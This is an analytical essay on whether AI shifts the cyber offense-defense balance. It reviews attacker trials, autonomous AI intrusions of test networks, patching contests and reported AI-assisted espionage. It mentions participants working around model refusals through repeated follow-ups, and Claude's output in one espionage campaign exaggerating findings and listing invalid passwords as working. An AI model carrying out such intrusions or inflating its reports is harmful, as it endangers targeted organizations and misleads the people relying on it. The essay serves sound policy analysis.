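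If defenders lack parity with a state attacker, the harm could go well beyond more frequent data theft. In a separate RAND perspective, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected. He thinks a shortage of human experts has been the main limit and that AI will ease it. A state that can now staff only a few difficult intrusions at a time could then attempt many at once against power, transport and communications, while defenders without comparable AI would still have only their current experts.

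## What tests, real attacks and other experts say about the argument

If a shortage of experts has limited cyberattacks, as Sulmeyer thinks, then AI that does an expert's work should increase the number of attackers and so raise the threat term in Heitzenrater's formula. Other RAND researchers have tested this twice and got very different results.

### Tests of attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, commissioned the earlier of the two studies, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants worked on three "attack chains", each a sequence of tasks that make up a complete attack. Half could use AI models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could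 not.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. The sample was small, and RAND describes the gains in completing whole chains as generally statistically insignificant. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't, and chance alone could shift the difference in their completion rates by about 20 points either way. The true gain for novices could then be anything from roughly zero to nearly 40 points, so the trial neither established that AI helped them nor ruled out a large benefit.

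The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of them needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using a model without safeguards might have done better.

The later study made the trial look out of date within a month. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that runs commands itself, using models available in April 2026. People in the trial had eight hours. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

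The models were newer and an agent did work that chatbot users had to do themselves, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed, but an attacker benefits from both changes.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use another model's progress in breaking into the same target. They warn that agents may be able to exploit systems that are only partly patched or not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. Heitzenrater counts a repaired flaw as gone, so the argument depends on repairs being complete.

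AISI has since built a much harder target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a way into its earlier ranges, but not into this one. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Three OpenAI models attacked it without human help:

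| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A model first finished one of AISI's older and weaker ranges only in April. AISI reported at the time that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several conditions on Zero Energy that favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, though no passwords. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test provides very little evidence about the post-engagement phase.

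It is more informative about the pre-engagement phase. Experts designed and reviewed this network, and a model still found a way in for $168. That supports Heitzenrater's premise that AI makes searching cheap, because the owner of such a network could pay the same $168 before an attacker does. Even twelve runs would cost about $2,000. A test of his conclusion would also require repairing whatever the models found and then running them again. If the next way in took 150 hours to find instead of 15, repair would be making attacks more expensive. If it took another 15, the network would have too many ways in for the first repairs to matter much.

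Real products may be harder to attack than simulated networks. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of those rated elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 percent, 17 percent and none. Neither model solved an elite challenge, as one would expect if careful engineering works, but the other scores rose so fast that this may not last.

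### Whether repair keeps up

There are fewer tests of defense. The largest was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded in August 2025, shortly before Heitzenrater's paper came out. Finalists built systems that searched widely used open-source programs for flaws and patched them without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

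These results are good evidence for Heitzenrater's claim that AI lowers the cost of repair as well as search. But the systems repaired 80 percent of the planted flaws they found and only 61 percent of the real ones. They found only 18 real flaws, so the difference could be chance. The contest also didn't test installing the patches on computers in use, such as a hospital's.

Vendors have since fixed flaws on a much larger scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previewed a November 2026 speech in which NCSC chief Richard Horne said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. He added that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand in one month.

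That figure allows a rough check on the idea of a finite list. The kernel has about 40 million lines of code. At Heitzenrater's rate of one vulnerability per 20,000 lines, it would contain about 2,000, so its developers would have removed half of them in a month. If he is right about the rate, the monthly count should drop sharply soon. If it stays near a thousand for a year, the kernel has far more flaws than his example implies, or developers are adding them nearly as fast as they remove them. Many of the thousand may be useless to an attacker, though, because the kernel's maintainers assign a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might affect security.

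So vendors are finding and fixing flaws faster, as Heitzenrater predicted. There is much less evidence that their customers are installing the fixes faster.

### Observed attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. If human labor limited the group, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. In practice the gain was smaller, because Claude's output exaggerated its findings and sometimes listed invalid passwords as working, so people had to check it.

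The case shows that a small team can attempt more than before, which again raises the threat term. It doesn't show whether flaws are becoming scarcer. Anthropic caught the group because the group was using Anthropic's own service. Defenders can't rely on this kind of detection, because no such company is watching an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

In November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software built for authorized security testing, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents, but the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

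Three weeks earlier, British officials had said they saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found vulnerabilities. The two accounts are compatible, because the number of attacks that use AI can rise while attackers mostly ignore the new flaws. The agency's description of the weaknesses suggests that this is what happened.

This partly supports Heitzenrater's argument. Vendors have published fixes for an enormous number of flaws, each of which attackers could have studied, but no matching wave of attacks had followed by early November. Defenders may be fixing flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, or attackers may not have needed new flaws because the old ones still work. The second explanation fits the NCSC's account better. If it is right, his idea of a finite list of flaws has not yet been tested, because a shortage of new flaws wouldn't hinder attackers who can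 still use plenty of old ones.

Removing flaws from code also would not stop attackers who log in with exposed passwords. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

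### Organizations that install patches slowly

Old weaknesses are most common in trailing-edge organizations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that because AI will let attackers develop exploits sooner, these organizations will have to fix flaws faster than today's best defenders do and use more resilient software.

When a vendor finds and patches more flaws, organizations that install patches slowly can be worse off at first. Attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch. Suppose a vendor patches 10 flaws a month, attackers need 30 days to turn each patch into an exploit, and a clinic takes 60 days to install it. Each flaw is then usable against the clinic for 30 days, and about 10 are open at any given time. Now suppose AI lets the vendor patch 50 flaws a month and lets attackers build an exploit in one day. If the clinic still takes 60 days,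 each flaw is usable for 59 days, and about 98 are open at any given time. Under the same change, a company that installs every patch in two days goes from no open flaws to an average of fewer than two.

The numbers are invented, but they show how the same progress can leave a well-run company almost as safe as before and a clinic in serious trouble. If Heitzenrater is right, the clinic's trouble should be temporary, though the clinic still has to survive it. Once the vendor runs low on flaws to find, it will publish fewer patches, and the clinic's backlog will shrink.

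Heitzenrater would accept much of this, since he thinks adoption is the weakest of his conditions. But it suggests that AI parity is the wrong goal in some places. A clinic with the best model but nobody to install patches still takes 60 days to get them installed. It might gain more by renting software that the vendor runs and updates, because it would then get each patch as soon as the vendor installs it. That works for email and patient records but not for an old scanner.

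In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames years of underinvestment, or "tech on the cheap", for leaving British organizations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses. It warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. CSIS expects large technology companies to protect themselves and their users because they have the money and the motive. It wants a coalition of private companies, ideally with government backing, to help secure open-source software, small businesses and old industrial control systems.

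### Forecasts by other experts

CSET's May 2025 paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, is the most cautious about giving an overall answer. It lists 44 ways AI might change the balance or the character of cyber conflict, and concludes that the subject has too many parts for one verdict. CSET puts the hardening of systems and the tactics of an engagement in separate categories, much as Heitzenrater separates the time before an attack from the time after. He goes further by claiming that the gains from hardening decide the overall result. CSET's list is a reason to doubt that claim, but it doesn't show that he is wrong, because one effect could still outweigh the rest. CSET and Heitzenrater agree that defenders can improve their odds through their own choices.

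The National Academies come closest to Heitzenrater's view. Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, the news release for their study, says that AI can strengthen cybersecurity in the long run if governments and companies invest and coordinate. Heitzenrater attaches similar conditions. The Academies disagree with him about the near term, when they expect the risks to rise. They also keep the rule that attackers need only succeed once, which he argues AI will weaken. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that shifts in the balance may be significant and still hard to measure. This fits the evidence so far, since most tests measure only the attacker.

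David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, disagrees with Heitzenrater more directly. Martin reports that Chismon argued in September 2026 that AI helps attackers more because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a victim's server, but a defender's agent that crashes the company's own server causes the harm it was supposed to prevent. Heitzenrater proposes authorizing automatic patching to try to remove this disadvantage. If that works, Chismon's objection will weaken, but for now his view describes most organizations better than Heitzenrater's does.

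CNAS is also more worried than Heitzenrater. Its September 2025 report accepted that AI had traditionally helped defenders, but argued that frontier AI could reverse this. CNAS warns that without government intervention, advanced AI could give attackers "a decisive and dangerous advantage". Heitzenrater also wants the government to act, so the two differ mainly over what happens if it does too little. CNAS recommends clearer federal rules on reasonable care and on liability for cyber harms from frontier AI, which address Anderson's problem of misplaced losses more directly than anything in Heitzenrater's proposed initiative.

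Prices have changed since CNAS warned that defenders might be unable to afford frontier AI across their whole attack surface. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* lists AISI's costs for a single long test on one of its ranges as about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender who ran one such test on each of 100 components would pay $8,500 at the highest price and $119 at the lowest. An attacker who tested only one component would still pay a hundredth as much, but few companies would skip the tests to save $8,500.

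CNAS's concern is still valid where the best model finds flaws that cheaper ones miss. An attacker can then pay to run the best model on one component while the defender searches all 100 with a weaker one. Counting one test per component also underestimates the defender's costs, because the defender has to keep looking after finding the first way in.
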